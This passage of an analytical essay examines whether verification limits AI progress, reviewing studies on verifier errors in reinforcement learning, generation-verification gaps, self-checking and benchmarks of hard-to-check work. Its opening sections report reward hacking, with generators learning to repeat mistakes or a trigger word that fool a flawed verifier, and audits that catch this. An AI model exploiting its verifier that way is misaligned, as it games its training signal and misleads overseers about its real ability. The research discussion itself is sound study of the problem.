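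False positives cap the gains from training when the generator can repeat the same accepted mistake across problems. Many real false positives can't be repeated this way. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which weak tests for short Python programs inflated the training score by about 8 points. Accuracy on new problems barely changed, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. A gap in one problem's tests probably helps the generator little on the next problem, unlike a word that fools the verifier on every problem.

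If a flawed verifier causes a plateau, better verification should lift it. Egashira and colleagues tested this by using the perfect verifier for some training steps and the flawed one for the rest. Using the perfect verifier for one step in ten was mostly enough to delay improvement rather than stop it. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

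This is good evidence for the second premise and for a ceiling, as long as the verifier stays fixed and has an error the generator can find and repeat. Developers who notice the problem can stop training early, as DeepSeek did with its reward model, or repair the verifier, as the Qwen Team did for coding tasks.

It is hard to notice when a model is exploiting a verifier's errors, because the training score looks the same as when the model is improving. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The developer needs extra information, such as audits that check some answers more carefully. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and made correct answers more common.

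## Whether checking work stays easier than producing it

An audit helps only if a more careful check can find the mistakes. The third premise of the bottleneck argument is that finding them gets harder over time, because better generators make subtler mistakes and verifiers don't improve as fast. Many people have the opposite intuition, that verifiers should be able to stay ahead because judging work is easier than doing it. Whether they are right depends partly on what "easier" means.

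### Three meanings of "easier"

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, measures difficulty by the number of steps a computation needs, so checking a solution is easier than finding one if it takes fewer steps. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If so, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, including Sudoku on ever larger grids, a version of one of Wei's examples. The theory describes how the work grows in the worst case, so it can't be used to predict how long one ordinary puzzle takes.

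Checking can also take *less time or money* than producing. A lawyer might need a week to draft a contract but only four hours to review one. But if a model drafts the contract for a dollar, the review costs far more than the draft. Even when checking takes much less time than producing, it can still take too long. If a project takes a million hours of work and a proper review takes 1% of that, the review takes 10,000 hours.

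Finally, a model may be *more accurate* at judging answers than at producing them. The two accuracies are hard to compare directly, because a model that guesses will get about half of true-or-false questions right but will almost never name the right capital city. Even if checking takes fewer computing steps than producing an answer, it may not be more accurate. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* argues that complexity theory is irrelevant to language models to the extent that they approximately retrieve what they have seen rather than work through an algorithm.

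### Wentworth's argument and the replies

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people read too much into P versus NP. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So even if P and NP are different, this shows that checking is easier than solving only among those problems.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually finishes instead of running forever. This is trivial, since any program that prints a word and stops will do. But checking an arbitrary answer is impossible in general, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

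In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his refrigerator or water bottle, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects AI systems' work on alignment (getting AI to do what people want) to be bad in ways that also go unnoticed. Wentworth reads Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, as thinking instead that checking is generally easy.

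One reply is that a judge can reject whatever it can't check. A commenter compares the halting problem to building a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is hard to tell whether a pile is barely over six inches, but the judge can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

The judge can also demand evidence. Another commenter gives the example of semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Making one is easy: multiplying 89 by 97 gives 8,633. But a judge who sees only the product has to find its factors to check it, which is impractical on ordinary computers when the primes have hundreds of digits. If the generator also has to provide the two primes, the check becomes easy.

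This policy could work well in training, where false negatives mostly delay learning. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected all answers in English, their models found other forms that it accepted. A verifier that rejects unclear work might similarly teach a generator to write clearly. But some useful work comes with no evidence that a judge can assess. Wentworth says that even if an AI gave him a proof that a certain refrigerator was best for him, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what he values.

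He also replies that the halting problem is hard because the verifier must handle *any* input, including input an adversary designed to fool it. A judge who rejects unclear work can still be fooled by work that looks clear but hides a flaw. Several commenters think the assumption of an adversary limits the example, since it is often easy to tell whether a particular program halts. That seems right for ordinary work, but reinforcement learning creates a similar problem without any intent to deceive, because any mistake the verifier accepts becomes more common.

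Wentworth's main opponent in the comments replies that hidden flaws are hard to find but usually easy to confirm. An expert may need weeks to find a security hole in a program, but once someone points it out, others can check the claim or demonstrate the attack. A second AI could therefore search for flaws, which is an idea behind methods such as debate. The same commenter had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Another participant objects that confirming one flaw is different from confirming that no flaws remain.

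The two sides also apply different standards. Wentworth says reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. His opponent thinks a meaningful chance of catching fraud is often enough to make delegation work. Wentworth's standard is better for running a nuclear plant on AI-written software. For training, a verifier that misses many errors can still be useful, as long as the generator doesn't learn to repeat them.

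He adds that a lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence, because people wouldn't notice flaws that they can't detect. His opponent proposes measuring how well checking works in cases where the truth is known, which researchers have since done with language models.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a generator's answers improve when a verifier filters or re-weights them. For a generator G and a verifier V, they define the *generation-verification gap* as

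$$\text{gap}(G,V) = J\big(G[w(\hat{u}_V)]\big) - J(G)$$

J is the average quality of the answers, which is accuracy for right-or-wrong questions. û_V is the verifier's score for an answer, and w turns that score into a weight. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, G[w(û_V)] is the set of accepted answers. When G and V are the same model, the gap measures how much the model can gain by checking its own work.

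In the paper's example, a model writes five answers to a question about babysitting wages, and three are right. The verifier accepts three of the five, and two of those are right. Accuracy rises from 60% for all five answers to 66.7% for the accepted ones, so the gap is 6.7 points.

A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a *relative gap*. For each question, they divide the improvement by the largest possible improvement, then average over questions. In the babysitting example, the ratio is 6.7 divided by 40, or about 17%.

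The two measures can move in opposite directions. The formula for the accuracy of accepted answers shows how, again with t and f as the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts:

| Generator's accuracy | t | f | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 49 points | 62% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 97% | 17 points | 86% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 92% | 12 points | 62% |

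The top two rows have the same verifier, but as the generator improves, the gap shrinks and the relative gap grows. In the bottom row, the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers instead of 10%, but the relative gap is the same as in the top row. Neither measure alone shows whether mistakes have become harder to detect.

Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to each mathematics question and checked each answer once. With the more stable checking methods, such as reasoning about an answer and then scoring it from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew with the computing used in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). The team conjectures that each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

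This trend is good evidence that self-checking remained useful as these models grew, but it doesn't establish that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Larger models also solve more problems, and the table shows that this alone can raise the relative gap.

Song and colleagues also varied the generator and the verifier separately. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models on grade-school mathematics, with sizes in billions of parameters:

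| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Larger verifiers helped more, and larger generators gained less from a given verifier. The team says the gains were smaller because larger generators' errors are harder to detect. That may be true, but larger generators also make fewer errors, which leaves less to gain.

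The third premise concerns what happens when the generator and verifier both improve, so the most relevant comparison is between models that check their own answers. As model size increased from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap rose slightly, from 2.0 to 2.3 points, although the larger generator had fewer mistakes left to remove. These results show no sign that the verifier fell behind, but they cover only one family of models on easy problems.

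### Tasks where the gap vanishes

Qwen-2 models correctly answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, depending on their size, but filtering answers with their own checks raised accuracy by less than one point at every size. Song and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact and checking it draw on the same knowledge. A model that has learned the wrong release year for a film would give that year and then approve it.

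The team also tested the models on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, which anyone who knows the rules can check in seconds. Although checking took fewer steps than solving for all four Qwen-2 models, the three smaller ones gained essentially nothing from checking their solutions. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but filtering its solutions added 17 percentage points, roughly tripling its accuracy. Song and colleagues think the smaller models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but not Sudoku.

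Training can also nearly close the gap. When models checked their own answers, trained on the ones they accepted and repeated the process, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for large and small models alike. The models also became less likely to find a rare right answer among many samples. Once a model has learned what it can from its own checks, more checks of the same kind add little. A small gap after such training doesn't mean the model has got worse at checking.

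### Whether stronger models make subtler mistakes

*Variation in Verification* tested whether stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect, separately from how many they make. It compared wrong answers to the same problems, using only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar for nearly all of the 15 verifiers, and it also appeared in tests of general knowledge and of reasoning about written passages.

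Even if the verifier accepted every right answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer was right by about 3.1 for the weaker generator and by only 1.2 for the stronger one. Examples in the paper suggest that this is because weak models contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to spot, whereas when strong models err, they make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

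On the hardest problems, and on answers by strong generators, GPT-4o offered little advantage as a verifier over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. *Variation in Verification* concludes that making verifiers larger can't by itself solve the problem. The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was among the strongest verifiers tested. The results show that a fixed verifier falls behind when the generator improves, but not what happens when developers upgrade the verifier to match.

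Newer models have similar trouble with harder mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), frontier models missed critical errors in university and doctoral-level proofs, and the models that were best at writing proofs were not necessarily best at checking them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) graded individual steps in answers to difficult open-ended problems. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were worst at catching errors in Gemini's answers, so GPT-5 was better at catching its own errors than Gemini's.

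Some of these failures may come from unreliable checking rather than a lack of ability. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) searched for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With 12 prompts, the model found all but three. This is the verifier's equivalent of coverage, since an error counted as found if any of the prompts revealed it. The team also chose the prompts using the same proofs, so the result doesn't show that the model is a nearly perfect verifier. Someone still has to separate the real errors from any false alarms, though confirming a specific error is often easier than finding it, as Wentworth's opponent argued.

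### Models that check their own answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models checking their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from different families. They used 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, this is much the same as Song and colleagues' absolute gap.

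Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model in another family check them. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The more similar the verifier's solutions were to the generator's, the more of the generator's wrong answers the verifier accepted. Presumably, a model that tends to produce a faulty line of reasoning also tends to accept it when checking.

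Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems sharpened the contrast. Qwen models trained this way solved more problems and became better at checking answers from other model families, but gained less from checking their own.

This seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that self-checking becomes more useful with scale. Part of the conflict comes from the measures, since Song and colleagues found the trend only in the relative gap, and verifier gain is an absolute measure. The models also differ, as Song and colleagues used base models, while Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains for newer reasoning models.

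Those newer models often check their work before they give an answer. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already caught the mistakes it can recognise, a second check will find few more. This explanation is plausible, though the phrases don't prove that the checks worked. A small gap can therefore be a sign of success, because the model already uses its verification skill while producing answers.

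*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) reports the same kind of result more pessimistically. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each of 86 problems from the AIME mathematics contest. At least one answer was right for 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right one from its own answers for only 41.9%. According to Jain, self-selection recovered 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time.

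This is a gain of about 7 points by Song and colleagues' approach, so the model's judgement added something. Jain focuses on the 13-point difference between the accuracy of the model's choices and its coverage. Both descriptions are correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the "generation-verification gap" in a third way, as the accuracy of a selected answer minus that of a single attempt. It counts a majority vote as a way of selecting, so a model can have a gap in this sense without examining any answer.

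Jain calls the shortfall a structural ceiling on self-improvement and says it widens as generators improve. The evidence is thin. The trend is based on two models, and the other, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43% of its possible improvement. A stronger outside verifier raised accuracy by 3.5 points and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3, but on a set of 86 problems those changes amount to three problems and two problems, respectively.

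In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to produce better answers did not bring a matching improvement in its ability to check them, even on the same task. Training models to check their answers, however, did make them better at reasoning. Verifiers may therefore lag partly because developers train models mainly to generate answers, and that focus could be changed.

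### Recognising facts and recalling them

Song and colleagues found practically no gap on trivia, but Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a large one. They invented 150 facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on rewordings of each. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could recall it. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

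Commercial models show a similar pattern with real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When given suggested scores to judge, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These rates imply that if the model judges a right score and a wrong score for the same game separately, it will accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2%.

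The apparent conflict with Song and colleagues arises because the candidate answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied them in these tests, so the model could recognise a score it would not have produced. Song and colleagues had each model check its own answers, and filtering those can't help if the right answer isn't among them. The wrong answers are also ones the model found plausible. A model may therefore be useful for checking someone else's facts even if it can't improve its own answers by checking them.

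This advantage doesn't always last. For widely reported facts, such as recent stock market prices, models came to recall answers as reliably as they checked them. Updates could even make producing an answer more reliable than checking one. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact in the training data with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. Used as a verifier, such a model would approve outdated answers that it no longer gives. Commercial models made a related mistake with pop charts, rejecting songs that had held the position in question a week earlier or later less often than random songs from the top ten.

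More reasoning left both recall and overall verification accuracy about the same. On stock market prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong together more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Using a verifier from a different model family reduced shared errors in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but it evidently doesn't eliminate them.

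### How far the measurements reach

Although the studies use different definitions, their results agree that a fixed verifier becomes less useful as the generator improves, and that strong reasoning models gain little from rechecking their own answers. The results also agree that gains depend on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics, Sudoku and logic than in subjects that depend on specialised knowledge, and Song and colleagues had found much the same with trivia.

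There is therefore good evidence for the first half of the third premise, that mistakes get harder to detect, when language models check other language models. There is much less evidence for the second half, that verifiers improve more slowly. Song and colleagues found that larger models' checking kept pace with their own mistakes, and that reasoning training improved checking across model families. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that developers can train models directly to verify.

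Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 72 billion parameters, and results from small models can understate or overstate the benefit of checking. Testing only the smaller Qwen-2 models would have suggested that language models can't benefit from checking Sudoku, while how little Qwen3 gains from checking itself is not visible in results from older models. Most of the experiments also prompted general-purpose models to check work, rather than using models trained as verifiers or equipped with tools such as a proof checker.

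All the studies needed questions with known answers to measure accuracy, so they left out the hard-to-check tasks that matter most to the bottleneck argument. Contest mathematics is particularly convenient because each AIME answer is a whole number, which a program can grade perfectly. But a correct number can come from faulty reasoning, so these tests are weaker evidence of whether a model can check a proof.

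Contest problems can also be checked by solving them again, which may not work for other kinds of task. Examples in *Variation in Verification* suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which would explain why they reject more right answers as problems get harder. A model can solve a contest problem again in a few minutes, but repeating a year-long research project would take about as much work as the original, and a verifier that couldn't have done the project itself couldn't check it this way.

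## Whether progress is slower on tasks that are hard to check

The fourth premise of the bottleneck argument is that the skill models gain on checkable tasks doesn't carry over well enough to other tasks. If so, models should improve more slowly on tasks that are hard to check. This is awkward to test, because measuring progress on a task requires judging the work. Researchers usually pay people to do this. A client can decide whether to accept a floor plan, for example, but can't do so millions of times in a training run. Researchers can therefore measure how good models are at some work that is hard to check in training.

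### Mathematics and tested code

Mathematics and theoretical computer science saw major progress in 2026. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as any problem in NP. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years and who saw a completely new construction in the proof.

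The same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published a faster algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof. The algorithm's running time grows as the list's length to the power of 1.9992, and many computer scientists had assumed that the exponent couldn't be lower than 2. In November, OpenAI released a method for linear programming (finding the best outcome under linear constraints) in which the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls finding such a method one of the two big open problems in optimization. Jack Clark reports in his newsletter that the start-up Physical Superintelligence used another unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster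 than ordinary ones.

Models also improved quickly on code that comes with tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Anthropic also gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run faster without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

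In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench, was no longer a useful test, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs. Once a model can fix nearly every bug, these wrongly rejected repairs make up a growing share of its remaining failures, and its score stops rising even if the model keeps improving.

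All this fits Wei's prediction that AI will solve checkable tasks, but the fourth premise is about the other tasks.

### Work that people have to judge

The tests on SWE-bench also pass code that isn't good enough. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that models with high scores on such benchmarks often write changes that the software's maintainers would reject. Lu, Pan and colleagues (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026) cite this as a reason to measure whether a maintainer would accept a change into the project.

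More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects for FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition. They spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would look for in a review. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores 0, and other changes get a weighted score for things like correctness, style and test quality. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks but 13.4% on the hardest 50.

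Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. The rise from 13.4% to 49.1% does not measure progress, because the tasks changed. The score is also not the share of changes a maintainer would merge, since a change that meets the blocking criteria can still lose points on the others.

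The two versions show how much a model's apparent skill depends on the standard. Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 were 10 points apart on version 1.1 and 28 points apart on version 2.0. Many of the new criteria concern things a careful programmer would infer without being told. For example, if the user reports a bug and similar code has the same bug, the model should fix both. Weaker models may be worse at such inferences, but the new tasks also require changes to 67% more files, which could explain some of the difference.

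FrontierCode also shows that experts can turn some of their judgement into an automatic check, given enough time. At 40 hours each, 10,000 training tasks would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 working years. That would be expensive but possible for a large AI company. Even then, the experts would make mistakes. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, and its reviewers often found subtle problems in the merged versions. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

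The Remote Labor Index covers work further from programming. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and 3D models of jewellery. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the highest rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release in October 2025 to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

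This is probably the best single piece of evidence against a general slowdown on hard-to-check work. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an LLM judge that opened each file in the right application and inspected it as a client would. It set the judge's threshold so that the acceptance rate for earlier models matched the human one, then applied the judge to two newer models:

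| Model | Rate according to people | Rate according to the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted every Opus 4.8 project that people accepted, fewer than half of the projects it accepted were good enough. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice, and today's agents are not good at operating 3D software. So no cheap and accurate verifier for this work existed, at least outside the AI companies, while the automation rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

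Some of that rise came from better set-ups. For its newer results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project and more professional software. It also added a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. This critic improved the results, even though an LLM judge was bad at deciding whether finished work was acceptable. A critic can help by pointing out that a plan is missing a window, even if it can't tell whether the whole plan meets professional standards.

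It is also unclear why the models improved. Skill may have carried over from mathematics and code, which would make the fourth premise wrong for these tasks. Or developers may have built private graders for design work and trained models with them. The fourth premise could then still be true, but verification would have been less of an obstacle than the third premise suggests. Either way, progress was faster than the bottleneck argument predicts.

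On tasks that are hard to check, AI models still perform well below the level the best models reach in mathematics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities. That is what one would expect if abilities are uneven, but a single round of tests can't show whether the gap with mathematics is growing.

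### The dispute over a single curve

In June 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the gap between tasks that are easy and hard to check isn't growing. It wrote that every capability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve", and that the curve had not yet flattened. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress on unverifiable tasks to plateau at a lower level. Anthropic's evidence bears on whether the less measurable abilities have kept up so far, but rising scores can't rule out a later plateau.

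Part of that evidence comes from how Anthropic's staff use Claude for programming. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The research on self-checking found that models tend to be lenient towards errors made by models from their own family, and the judge for the Remote Labor Index exaggerated the progress of newer models.

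Growing leniency alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 26% to 76%. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successes and, at first, 10% of failures. A measured rate of 26% would then mean Claude succeeded 20% of the time. For the measured rate to reach 76% with no real improvement, the judge would have to start accepting about 73% of failures. If it started accepting 50% of them, the true success rate would still have risen to 65%. The Remote Labor Index is much more sensitive to wrongly accepted work because nearly all the work fails, so accepting one failure in ten can double the measured rate.

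A bigger weakness is that an open-ended task isn't necessarily hard to check. In Anthropic's own example, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the one responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Nobody knew in advance what the answer would look like, but it was easy to check by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. The 76% figure therefore measures how well models handle vague instructions more than how well they do without a verifier. It may also have risen partly because engineers came to trust Claude more and corrected it less.

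Anthropic's other experiment comes closer to testing judgement. Anthropic looked through sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

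Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't mean Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers, because it chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If all moments resembled one of these two sets, a model that won 64% of the first and 20% of the second would win more than half overall only if the researchers had gone wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. That seems unlikely for professional researchers.

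The low figure helps Anthropic's case in one respect, since a judge that simply preferred Claude's suggestions would have preferred them in both sets. The change from 51% to 64%, or about 17 more wins out of 129, is what matters for the dispute, because both models faced the same kind of moment. Anthropic gives no such trend for the moments when the researcher chose well, so it isn't clear whether newer models have become better at recognising a good plan or only at avoiding an obvious mistake.

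Anthropic's fallback argument is that research judgement may not matter so much. Ideas like the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is already good at that. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, is less sure. Interviewed in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says a model can write far more code than a person without making researchers 100 times as productive. They get held up wherever the model has worse judgement or can't check itself well enough.

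One of Anthropic's examples gives some support to both views. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to improve how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% over a combined 800 hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the score was an imperfect measure of what the researchers wanted.

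### Repeatability, data and pass marks

Even if AI turns out to be worse at hard-to-check tasks, the difficulty of checking may not be the reason. Dwarkesh's main counterexample in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* is computer use, where a model operates ordinary software and websites. It is easy to tell whether the model ordered the right item from a shop, but Dwarkesh thinks models have improved at computer use much more slowly than at coding.

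He suggests that a task also has to be "grindable", which combines Karpathy's conditions that a model can restart a task and attempt it many times. A developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon will detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of sites like Gmail and Slack, but so far this has taken a lot of manual work.

Checking and repeating can come apart in either direction:

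| Task | Cheap to check? | Cheap to repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug that good tests cover | Yes | Yes |
| Ordering from a live online shop | Yes | No |
| Animating an advertisement | No | Yes |
| Winning a court case | Only after months or years | No |

Only the middle two rows help separate the effect of checkability from that of repeatability. If checkability matters more, models should improve faster at online shopping than at animation. If repeatability matters more, they should improve faster at animation. Dwarkesh's impression of computer use and the Remote Labor Index results both suggest that repeatability matters more. This is rough evidence, because nobody has measured the two kinds of task on the same scale, and many of the index's projects also require computer use.

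Progress on computer use may also be slow for reasons unrelated to how easily the work can be checked or repeated. Dwarkesh notes that models see much less good visual data than text early in training, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. He expects rapid progress once models can build faithful copies of common applications by themselves. These copies would let models practice much more without making the results any easier to check, so a jump in performance would be good evidence for his view.

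How easy a task is to check also doesn't explain some results within the Remote Labor Index. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours. But they can't yet transcribe music to a professional standard, even though a transcription is fairly easy to check by playing it back and comparing it with the recording.

Court cases, elections and new businesses are the strongest examples for the bottleneck argument, because they are hard both to check and to repeat. Dwarkesh Patel says models have to learn such tasks from a small number of real attempts or rely on skills learned on other tasks. He calls it an open question whether reinforcement learning on other tasks will carry over that far. He sees a possible sign that it won't in a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on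 long ones. If skill doesn't always carry over from short tasks to long tasks of the same kind, it may not carry over from office work to running a company. But Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says in an interview with Patel that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. But he adds that if progress disappoints over the next decade, the most likely technical reason is that models became extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment and at little else.

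Pass marks can also hide progress on hard-to-check tasks. One example is the experiment in which two programs argue about an image. Models got closer to reproducing it long before they passed. GPT-4 Turbo filled the hardest parts with placeholders, and o1 was the first to build the search procedure properly, in one attempt out of three. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts succeeded. The list of 14 requirements could hardly distinguish between the earliest attempts, but it became a usable check once the models improved, without anyone having to invent a better verifier.

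The same effect can make progress look suddenly fast. Suppose the quality of a model's projects follows a bell curve, and clients accept only projects at least two standard deviations above the model's initial average. At first they accept about 2%. If the average rises by one standard deviation, they accept 16%, and if it rises by another, they accept 50%. The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% to 41.3%, which may reflect fairly steady improvement in the work. The low rates of 2025 were therefore poor evidence of a ceiling.

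### Choosing experiments

Many people in the field expect verification to matter most for research judgement, often called "taste", because it can take years to find out whether an idea was good. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this judgement by testing how well models choose experiments and interpret the results.

TasteVal has eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment but writes no code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one high-end chip or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. Models are compared with the best expert on each problem.

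The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multipliers have doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before then. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

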